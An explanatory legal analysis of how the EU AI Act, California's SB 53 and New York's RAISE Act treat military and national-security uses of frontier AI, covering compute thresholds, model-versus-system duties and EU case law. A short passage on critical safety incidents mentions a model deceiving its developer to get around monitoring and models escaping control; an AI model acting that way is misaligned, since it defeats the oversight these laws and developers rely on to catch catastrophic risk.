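# National-security exclusions in frontier AI safety laws: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

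## What the three laws require and how they leave government use out

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to document how they will prevent those models from causing severe harm, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union's is part of its AI Act, California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois has since enacted one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of the state laws. The EU, California and New York laws all exclude some government uses of AI, but they word the exclusions differently, so one law can cover a deployment that another excludes.

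These laws centre on the safety framework, a developer's written protocols for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous capability, such as expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and decides which test results would show that a model has it. If a model produces those results, the developer adds protections before release, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or filters on its answers. Companies created these frameworks themselves. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. While the practice was voluntary, a company could loosen its own thresholds and no regulator had grounds to object.

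California's legislature started from that practice. In the findings at the head of SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it acknowledges that the major developers already publish frameworks but complains that not all of them report consistently enough. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the point almost word for word. A developer still picks its own thresholds and tests, but it must publish its framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the companies design the safeguards because they hold most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

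The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not itself require them to write a "framework". That document comes from the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that the European Commission published in 2025. Providers may choose whether to sign the Code, but those that decline must show the Commission in some other way that they meet their duties under the Act.

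### Duties, supervisors and dates

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Frontier developers; the framework duty falls only on large ones | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; Code signatories do this through a written framework | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year | Same, but describing "in detail" how the developer handles each topic |
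| Publication | Model documentation for the AI Office; Code signatories publish summaries where reducing risk calls for it | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
| Incident report | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
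| Supervisor | European Commission, through its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Both state laws define a large frontier developer as one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, though the penalty clauses mention only large ones. New York defines "person" by listing companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a public agency that trained its own frontier model would not count as a developer there. California's chapter does not define the word.

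California and New York tie their main duties to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

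The list of critical safety incidents is narrower than the name suggests. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody and does modest damage can qualify only if the model deceived its developer in this way. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

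Older accounts of RAISE may describe provisions that have since been repealed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025, with a memo making her signature conditional on lawmakers agreeing to rewrite it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the rewrite, which repealed and replaced the original article. The rewrite removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit, the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the protections for employees who raise safety concerns. It also moved supervision from the state's homeland security division to the Department of Financial Services.

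The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its exclusion for federal activity.

### Four ways to leave government use out

The EU AI Act's exclusion depends on a system's purpose. An AI system (the product people use, as distinct from the model inside it) falls entirely outside the Act if companies or agencies market or use it exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This test works poorly when the same software is used both to draft personnel memos and to sort intelligence reports.

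California and New York put their main exclusion in the definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government". This narrows the dangers that a developer's framework has to address. Neither state exempts a model or a developer just because the customer is the Pentagon, so the developer must still have a framework. It must also still provide the basic part of the transparency report, which covers such things as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use, because none of those items depends on catastrophic risk.

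SB 53 also has a contract-conflict clause, under which the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The reach of California's law can therefore depend on contract terms that may be confidential. RAISE has no such clause.

The mildest option is to keep the duty but allow secrecy. California and New York let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect US national security, among other grounds. The developer must still do the underlying work, describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it as far as the security concern permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports go to the state in confidence because both states exempt them from public-records requests.

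These techniques differ in the records they leave. When a system falls under the EU exclusion, no one has a reason under the Act to document it. After a redaction, the full assessment still exists, and the public at least knows that part of it is missing. The state provisions also help fewer parties. An exclusion for *federal* activity does not help a county sheriff or a foreign defence ministry, whereas the EU exclusion depends on purpose and applies to public and private bodies alike.

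### How models reach government users

In both states, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model or build it into other software. The definition does not require a public release, and a government agency counts as a third party just as a bank does. The only exception is for access granted primarily to develop or evaluate the model. That exception would normally cover a government laboratory testing a model before launch, but not an agency using the model in its work.

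The simplest form of government deployment is a shared service, where civil servants use the same product on the same servers as commercial customers. The developer will normally have published a transparency report for that model already, and its staff can watch for misuse much as they do with any other account.

Some agencies get a separate government version of a model. The developer might fine-tune the model (train it further on selected material) so that it handles classified documents or refuses fewer requests from intelligence analysts, or it might host the unchanged model in a separate cloud. The difference matters in California and New York because a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model needs its own transparency report. A change in hosting alone probably doesn't count as a substantial modification.

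A model can also run as a copy on the government's own classified network, where the developer's staff may be unable to see what users ask or how the model responds. The developer may then never learn of an incident that the law would require it to report, and California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

An agency can also get a model through a contractor, when a defence firm buys access to the model, builds it into a product and sells that product to the agency. The developer may then have no contract with the government. This matters for SB 53 because its contract-conflict clause covers only agreements between a federal entity and a frontier developer. Under the EU Act, the contractor's product is an AI system containing another company's model, and the Act sets separate duties for the system and the model. Real arrangements can combine these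 forms of supply, and a contractor may well install a government version of a model on a classified network.

### The compute threshold

The two state laws, SB 53 and RAISE, apply only to frontier models, which they define as foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

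In 2025 that looked like a reasonable way to pick out the most capable models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post about how AI companies might agree to pace their progress. In it he stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included models that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

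The figure apparently includes the later stages of training, which both states count. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who clarified this on Twitter.

So a model can advance the frontier without meeting the legal definition of a "frontier model". If a federal agency installed a Claude model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, neither California nor New York would require a transparency report for it or a report of any incident involving it. Anthropic would not need to invoke national security, and the result would be the same if the customer were a hospital.

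The laws still cover Anthropic itself. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the line, and "most" implies that some Claude models are above it, though Kaplan did not publish a list. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models being above the line, and guesses that several of its Opus models are below it. These are an outsider's inferences, and Nesov's own earlier estimate for the Opus 4 series was 3 × 10^26, three times the legal line. If a close observer's estimates can be that far off, an agency or a state official has little hope of telling from outside whether a given model is covered.

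California's act provides limited coverage for models below the threshold. It encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models. Its whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size, so an employee who warns about a model under the threshold can still be protected. A company may also promise in its framework to treat all its models alike, but it is doubtful whether the attorney general could enforce that promise for a smaller model, because the act defines a framework in terms of catastrophic risk and defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

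Whether the laws cover a government version of a model depends partly on how it was trained. A version that the developer fine-tunes from a model above the compute threshold stays above it, because the original training run counts toward the total. Cooley points out that further training can also push a model that starts just below the threshold over it. The first version of RAISE covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, but the March amendment removed them. A contractor that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, since it has not itself used 10^26 operations, though Cooley advises companies in that position to check.

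By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, taking into account whether people outside the company could verify that a model meets it. The legislature would have to make any change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) goes further and proposes state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, but these are not law.

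The EU threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users. Many of the Claude models that fall outside the state definition may therefore still count as systemic-risk models in the EU, although backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" than 10^26, and how much less is not public. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the scope of a national-security exclusion matters under EU law but not in California or New York, where the model is below the threshold.

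## Deciding whether the EU exclusion for military and national-security use applies

The EU exclusion, in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, has three parts. The first puts "areas outside the scope of Union law" beyond the Act and preserves member states' powers over national security. The second is the main rule, which excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The third excludes systems that are not marketed in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes.

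The wording of the exclusion, in Article 2(3), has not changed since the Act passed in 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current text.

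### The wording, phrase by phrase

The opening words about Union law and national security mostly restate the treaties. The EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. A government therefore doesn't need authorisation under the AI Act to decide how to organise its intelligence service, or to entrust some of that service's work to a private body. A software vendor has to look at the main rule to find out whether the Act covers its product.

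That rule applies to systems "placed on the market, put into service, or used" for an excluded purpose, and these are separate events. A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, places the system on the market by first making it available in the EU. It puts the system into service by supplying it directly to a user, which the Act calls a "deployer", for first use. A company can sell a system for one purpose and a customer can use it for another, so the exclusion may apply to the provider but not the deployer, or the reverse.

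"Where and in so far" means that the exclusion covers an AI system only to the extent that it serves an excluded purpose. A defence ministry's use of a language model to sort intercepted messages is outside the Act, but the Act applies if the ministry's personnel department uses the same model to rank job applicants.

"With or without modification" means the ministry doesn't have to adapt the software first. An ordinary chatbot subscription can qualify, as can a version fine-tuned on classified reports.

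The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion most. If a provider also supplies a system for even one civilian or police purpose, the system comes under the Act. The evidence is largely in the provider's paperwork, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor whose brochure is addressed to "defence and law enforcement customers" will struggle to argue that it sells exclusively for defence.

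The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it treats a contractor that runs an intelligence tool for a ministry the same as the ministry. Critics say this phrase conflicts with EU case law.

The rule on output exists because the Act normally applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Suppose an American firm runs its own AI system in Virginia and emails threat assessments to a European defence ministry. The Act doesn't apply to the firm as long as the assessments are used in the EU only for defence or national security. If the ministry passes one to the tax authorities without telling the firm, that condition fails and the firm could still come under the Act.

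### The reasons for the exclusion, and mixed uses

Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, explains the reasons for the exclusion (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). For military and defence uses, the EU's lawmakers relied on Article 4(2) and the separate treaty rules for defence policy, and they considered public international law the better place to regulate lethal force. For national security, they relied on member states' sole responsibility for it, the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already govern that work.

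Those national rules vary. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, point to the Netherlands, where intelligence services law already requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, so the AI Act might add little. They are less comfortable about countries whose agencies have a questionable record. The argument from international law is also stronger for some military systems than for others. The laws of war limit whom an army may attack, but they barely cover whether a tool that summarises intelligence reports leaves out the important ones.

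Recital 24 also sets out what happens when a system has several purposes, or when its purpose changes.

| Situation | Supplier | Body using the system |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied only for defence or national security | No duties under the Act | No duties while its use stays within those purposes |
| Supplied for defence or national security and also for police or civilian purposes | Must make the system comply | No duties for its defence or security use |
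| Civilian or police product that a defence ministry adopts | Must still comply for the product it sells to others | No duties for its defence or security use |
| Defence system that someone later uses for police or civilian work, even temporarily | No new duty mentioned | Must ensure that the system complies |

Having some military purpose isn't enough to take a system out of the Act, although the recital's opening sentence could suggest otherwise because it omits the word "exclusively". The recital's treatment of mixed-purpose systems rules out that reading, and in any case a recital can't widen the article it explains.

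A company that supplies both police and security agencies can sell them all the same compliant system, since the recital leaves the security agency free to use it. A separate version makes sense only if the agency wants something the Act would forbid or make expensive. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) therefore seems to go too far in concluding that such companies will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that building systems just to avoid the Act would pay.

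### How national security entered the text

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only "AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year, Slovenia added national security to the exclusion in a compromise text while it held the rotating presidency of the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group in The Hague, objected to both versions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which seven other groups including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch endorsed, pointed out that the treaties never define "military purposes". It was unclear, for instance, whether an army that used facial recognition on a peacekeeping mission would be using it for a military purpose.

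ECNL's main objection to the national-security exclusion was that nobody can know in advance that a technology will be used only for national security. Its example was Pegasus, the NSO Group's spyware, which was nominally for national security but which governments allegedly also used, and abused, in law enforcement. ECNL warned that a government could revive practices the Act bans, such as live facial recognition in public places, by invoking national security. It also argued that the Act would not interfere with security policy, since most of the Act's requirements only ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure. Intelligence services presumably want those qualities too, although they may not want a regulator checking for them.

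ECNL proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and keeping any national-security exemption subject to EU law. The Council's negotiating position, settled on 18 November 2022, instead excluded military, defence and national-security uses. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed this to "the will of a number of Member States".

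*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) uses minutes of ambassadors' closed meetings to identify the member states that backed the exclusion. France's representative told the 18 November meeting that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. A source in the European Parliament told the reporters that this was one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and that the Parliament's side lost it.

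The negotiators went well beyond the 2021 proposal, adding defence and national security, the words about modification and type of entity, and the rule on output. Vogiatzoglou traces the language to a 2021 Council draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, in which member states first tried to exempt private companies' security work as well as their own. In her account, they were responding to a court defeat the year before.

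### The conflict with the Court of Justice

That defeat came at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020). The case concerned French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep records of whom all their customers contacted, when and from where. Nine governments, including France's, argued that the EU's privacy directive for electronic communications could not apply because the laws protected national security, which Article 4(2) reserves to member states.

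The Court rejected the argument, holding that the mere fact that a national measure protects national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The directive excluded "activities of the State", but storing customers' data is an activity of the telecoms company, even when the government orders it. Only measures that a state carried out itself, without imposing duties on the companies, fell outside the directive.

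Article 2(3) makes no such distinction. According to Vogiatzoglou, it therefore arguably contradicts the Court's case law. She treats that case law as part of EU primary law, the treaty-level rules that override ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. If she is right, the Court could refuse to extend the exclusion to private suppliers. ECNL (2022), summarising a legal opinion by the law professor Douwe Korff, also concludes that Article 4 does not stop the Court from reviewing these questions for compatibility with EU legislation and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

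Member states usually answer that national security is their responsibility alone. France, Hungary, Sweden and the Czech Republic made this argument to the Court before 2020 and were later among the governments pressing for the exclusion in the AI Act. The Court rejected the argument, but they could find a better one in its judgment.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court contrasted the privacy directive with an older data-protection directive, which excluded processing for public security, defence and state security no matter who carried it out. Because of that broader exclusion, the Court had ruled in 2006 that the older directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government to fight terrorism. The AI Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" looks much more like the older directive's wording. On this view, the 2020 decision depended on the wording of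 the privacy directive, and the legislature chose different wording for the AI Act.

This is a strong reply to the claim that Article 2(3) is invalid. The Court decided that Article 4(2) does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, from which Constantino and van der Linden conclude only that the treaty did not require the exclusion. Invalidity would require the further claim that the treaties forbid it. The facts also differ somewhat, because the telecoms companies had to store the data, whereas an AI vendor chooses to sell to a ministry. That difference might help the member states, since they are not compelling the vendor to act, or it might hurt them, since selling a product is the kind of commercial activity that EU market law exists to regulate.

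The case law will probably affect how broadly courts read the exclusion more than whether it survives. The Court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly. The Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices also call for a narrow interpretation of the Act's exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Data-protection and human-rights law can still apply to a system that the AI Act excludes.

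### National security and public security

The Act covers law enforcement, which it defines to include protection against threats to public security, so whether the exclusion applies can depend on whether a use serves public security or national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court described national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. That includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures.

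EU law defines public security in much the same way. Vogiatzoglou quotes an EU regulation on non-personal data under which public security involves a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat affecting one of the fundamental interests of society". Terrorism and cyberattacks can fall under either heading. The Court holds that threats to national security differ in nature and seriousness from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones. Before a state may order the retention of everyone's data, it must show that the threat is genuine and "present or foreseeable".

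That test suits an emergency order with an expiry date better than it suits a software purchase. A judge can ask whether a country faced a serious threat in a particular month, but a vendor that signs a five-year contract can't know which threats its customer will use the tool against in year four. ECNL also observed that a developer won't build one system for investigating drug gangs and another for bomb threats.

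The Article 2(3) exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, not on which agency is the customer. Constantino and van der Linden note that people use "national security" for the work of secret services, military intelligence and even police intelligence units. A spy agency that helps with an ordinary fraud case is doing law enforcement, and a police unit trying to stop an imminent terrorist attack can at least argue that it is protecting national security.

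Maggiore and colleagues report that police could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations or political protests if they have national-security concerns. This overstates the law, because having such a concern does not make national security the exclusive purpose of the surveillance, and a court could reject the label. But it may be closer to what would happen in practice. Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* points out that security programmes are often classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to discover a use and challenge it. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer interviewed by Maggiore and colleagues, expects the exemptions to have little effect because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, whom they also interviewed, replied that such oversight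 mostly starts after the violation.

### Whether a foreign government's security counts

Article 2(3) doesn't specify whose national security it means. Often this makes no difference, because the Act wouldn't apply to the system anyway. For example, the Act doesn't apply if the Pentagon runs a system in the United States and nobody in the EU uses its output. Similarly, a European company that supplies a system only to a ministry in Asia is not placing it on the EU market.

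Whether the exclusion covers foreign governments matters when they operate inside the EU. Suppose American forces at a base in Germany use an AI system to analyse intelligence. The Act covers deployers located in the EU, so the forces would have to comply unless the exclusion applies. Read literally, it does, because the main rule refers to "military, defence or national security purposes" without limiting them to those of member states.

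The reasons in recital 24 support that reading only in part. Article 4(2) protects the powers of EU member states, not those of the United States. But the recital also relies on international law, which governs every country's armed forces, and on the operational needs of security work, which every country has. The 2006 passenger-data ruling offers some support too, because the Court accepted that a security exclusion could cover transfers to a foreign government. The exclusion therefore probably covers allied forces at a base, but it is less certain to cover a foreign intelligence service whose work is unrelated to any member state's security.

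Article 2(4) has a separate exemption for police and other public authorities of non-EU countries. It covers their use of AI in law-enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, but only if their country provides adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights. A foreign police force that called its ordinary investigations "national security" would be trying to avoid that condition.

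### An example: a defence ministry lends its tool to the border police

Suppose a software company builds a tool on top of a large language model. The tool drafts summaries of intercepted messages and news reports for intelligence analysts. The company sells it to the defence ministry of an EU country, and the contract and manuals mention no other use. The exclusion applies, so the company has no duties under the Act for this tool, though the developer of the underlying model may still have some.

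A year later the ministry lends the tool to the border police for six months, to help them decide which arriving travellers to question. The police use falls under the Act, even though the loan is temporary. Under recital 24 the border police should ensure that the tool complies. They didn't build it, and the documents they need may be classified, or may not exist because nobody had to write them.

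The police's obligations depend on what they use the system for. The Act lists assessing a traveller's security risk as a high-risk use, but not translating a newspaper article. Constantino and van der Linden think a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk, so it would need to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems and carry a CE mark, the label for products that conform to EU rules. They ask what guarantees that this will happen, but don't find an answer.

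The police have until December 2027 to meet the duties for listed high-risk uses. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties by 16 months from August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. But the Act's bans already apply, so the police may not use the tool to predict, from profiling alone, whether a traveller will commit a crime.

Once the high-risk duties start, the police will want the vendor's help meeting them. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, whoever gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, and the original provider must supply documentation and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A defence vendor can therefore avoid the duty by including that statement in every contract. It is also unclear whether Article 25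 binds a vendor whose original sale was outside the Act.

The government might try to keep the exclusion by describing the border work as national security. That claim is reasonable if a known terrorist group is sending attackers across the border and a dedicated team uses the tool only to look for them. But if the same officers also use it to find cigarette smugglers and people who have overstayed their visas, the tool is no longer used exclusively for national security. The best evidence would be the terms of the loan and the tool's usage logs, both of which the government would hold.

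If the vendor takes part in the loan, for example by signing an amended licence that allows police use, it is arguably supplying the tool for a mixed purpose and would then itself have to make the tool comply with the Act. Either way, the ministry's analysts can keep using their own copy for intelligence work while the border police use theirs, because the Act applies only to the police copy.

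## Deciding whether EU duties still bind the developer of the underlying model

In the border-police example, the tool's vendor had no duties under the AI Act while only the defence ministry used the tool. But the vendor had built the tool on another company's large language model, and the Act treats that company separately. The duties that call for a safety framework and incident reports fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whereas the main rule of the EU exclusion mentions only "AI systems".

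A developer that sells a model in the EU therefore very probably still has its duties for that model when a defence ministry starts using it. There is serious doubt about whether the duties apply only when a company trains a model from scratch for a government's security work and supplies it to nobody else.

### Models and systems

A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Recital 97 of the Act, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission repeats this in its FAQ on the Act and adds that an AI agent, meaning software that can take actions as well as answer questions, will typically be a system with a general-purpose model inside it.

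Almost anything a ministry's analysts use is therefore a system, but the developer can deliver either a system or a model. A subscription to a finished chat product is a system with a model inside. A copy of the weights for the ministry's engineers to build on is only a model, and the exclusion's main rule does not mention that kind of delivery.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", and track and report serious incidents. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties don't bind the customer, so a company that supplies a model to a ministry can still be subject to the Act even if the ministry is not.

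### The textual reading

On the textual reading, the word "systems" in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act is deliberate, so the developer's duties apply whatever the customer does with the model. Other parts of Article 2 support this reading. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers of AI systems and, separately, to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. The drafters also named models when they wanted to exclude them. Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models" developed solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on systems or models before they reach the market or enter service.

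Recital 97 also states that the rules for models should apply when a model forms part of a system. This suggests that a developer keeps its EU duties even when its model is built into an excluded system.

The omission could still be an accident. The reference to "AI systems" dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. The drafting is also careless elsewhere. Article 2(6) refers to models "put into service", a term the Act defines only for systems. But the negotiators rewrote Article 2(3) after the 2021 proposal, and the final text mentions models in two nearby paragraphs, which makes an oversight less likely.

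The purpose of the model duties also supports the textual reading, because thieves can do the same damage with weights copied from a ministry's server as with weights copied from a bank's. The practical difficulty is that Article 55 requires the developer to keep track of serious incidents, but the Act gives it no right to learn about them from a ministry whose own use is excluded.

### The competence reading

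The competence reading relies on the opening words of Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which protect member states' powers over national security. Those words limit the chapter on models too, because they are not restricted to AI systems. They apply whatever type of entity a member state entrusts with national-security work, so a private company that trains a model for an intelligence service could benefit.

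The Commission's powers are the strongest support for this argument. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a provider to add safeguards to a model or recall it from the market. If an intelligence service is the model's only customer, a recall would take away one of the service's tools, and it is hard to see how that would leave national-security competences unaffected. Even a Commission evaluation of the model could reveal what the service can do.

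EU case law suggests that the duties still bind the developer. Vogiatzoglou, on Verfassungsblog, applies the distinction in *La Quadrature du Net* between states and companies to data protection, where national-security processing is exempt from EU rules only in so far as it relates to purely governmental authorities. A company selling a model is not a governmental authority. The phrase about entrusted entities helps the company's case somewhat, but a ministry that buys a software licence does not obviously entrust the seller with a state task.

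If the opening words already excluded everything that serves national security, the main rule and its "exclusively" test would have much less effect. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a provision without a function.

The AI Act's provisions on models contain no security exception that would support the competence reading. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes only models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 55 covers risks from the "use" of a model without specifying whose use. A court that accepted the competence reading would therefore have to hold that the treaties override these articles. It could do so because a regulation can't give the EU a power that the treaties withhold, but it would have good reason to limit the ruling to models made only for a member state's security work.

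### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider and when a model reaches the EU market. They do not settle the dispute, because they do not address Article 2(3), military use, defence or national security.

The Commission says it aims to ensure that "all general-purpose AI models used in the Union" comply, which gives some support to the textual reading. But it says this about models that enter the EU inside another company's system, so treating the statement as a position on defence would read too much into it.

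The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI models allow more than one reasonable interpretation. How the Act applies to defence-only models is a good example.

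### Placing a model on the market with one customer

The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. This does not require a public launch. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a commentary on models that companies use in-house, interprets such definitions term by term and turns to other EU product law where the Act leaves a term undefined. For example, the Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context.

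The same method works for a model with a single government customer, because the definition does not require a second buyer or a public release. The European Commission lists supplying a physical copy of a model and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure as ways of placing it on the market. A company that installs its model on the Polish defence ministry's classified network under a paid contract fits that description.

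"Putting into service" applies only to AI systems, but under recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. So selling a ministry a finished tool instead of the weights probably doesn't reduce the developer's EU duties.

The developer's stronger objection is that the connection appears only in recital 97, and, as Pistillo notes, a recital can't override the Act's articles. It could also argue that the exclusion removes the tool from the Act altogether, leaving recital 97 nothing to apply to. But Article 2(3) itself describes excluded systems as "put into service", which suggests that they still count as put into service even though the rules for systems don't apply to them.

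The research exclusions offer defence suppliers limited help. A laboratory that trains a model solely for scientific experiments may rely on Article 2(6), and a company testing a prototype before anyone receives it for use may rely on Article 2(8). Pistillo reads Article 2(6) as covering only models developed and used solely for scientific research. A model that sorts live intelligence has another purpose, even if a defence ministry's contract calls the project a pilot.

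A developer's duties under the Act can begin before it delivers the model. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training finishes. For a secret defence model, this requirement would be the first point of conflict, since the developer would have to disclose that the model existed.

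A ministry might instead train its own model. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but a ministry that keeps the model to itself has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission nevertheless counts a model as placed on the market if its owner uses it in internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU, and an intelligence service could well use its model that way. The competence reading is strongest here, because the state is doing the work itself and the Act would not impose duties on any company.

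### Three cases

The table gives the most likely answers, assuming that each model takes more than 10^25 operations to train and that its developer has not shown the Commission that the model lacks systemic risk. The second case has two rows because a company can make a defence version by modifying an existing model or by training a new one.

| Model | Placed on the EU market? | Do the framework duties cover it? | Must the assessment include the government use? |
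|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public and to a defence ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes, where that use could create systemic risk in the EU |
| The developer's modified version of a public model, supplied only to a defence ministry | Yes, as part of the public model | Yes | Yes, including any change to safeguards |
| Trained from scratch and supplied only to a defence ministry | Yes, if a company supplies it commercially | Yes on the textual reading, no on the competence reading | Depends on the same dispute |
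| Used by a US agency and never supplied in the EU | No | No | No |

If a developer sells a model to the public and later to a defence ministry, the public sale places the model on the market and the later sale doesn't undo that. The developer's framework must therefore cover the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that a developer that has signed the Code of Practice sends the framework and a report on the model to the AI Office.

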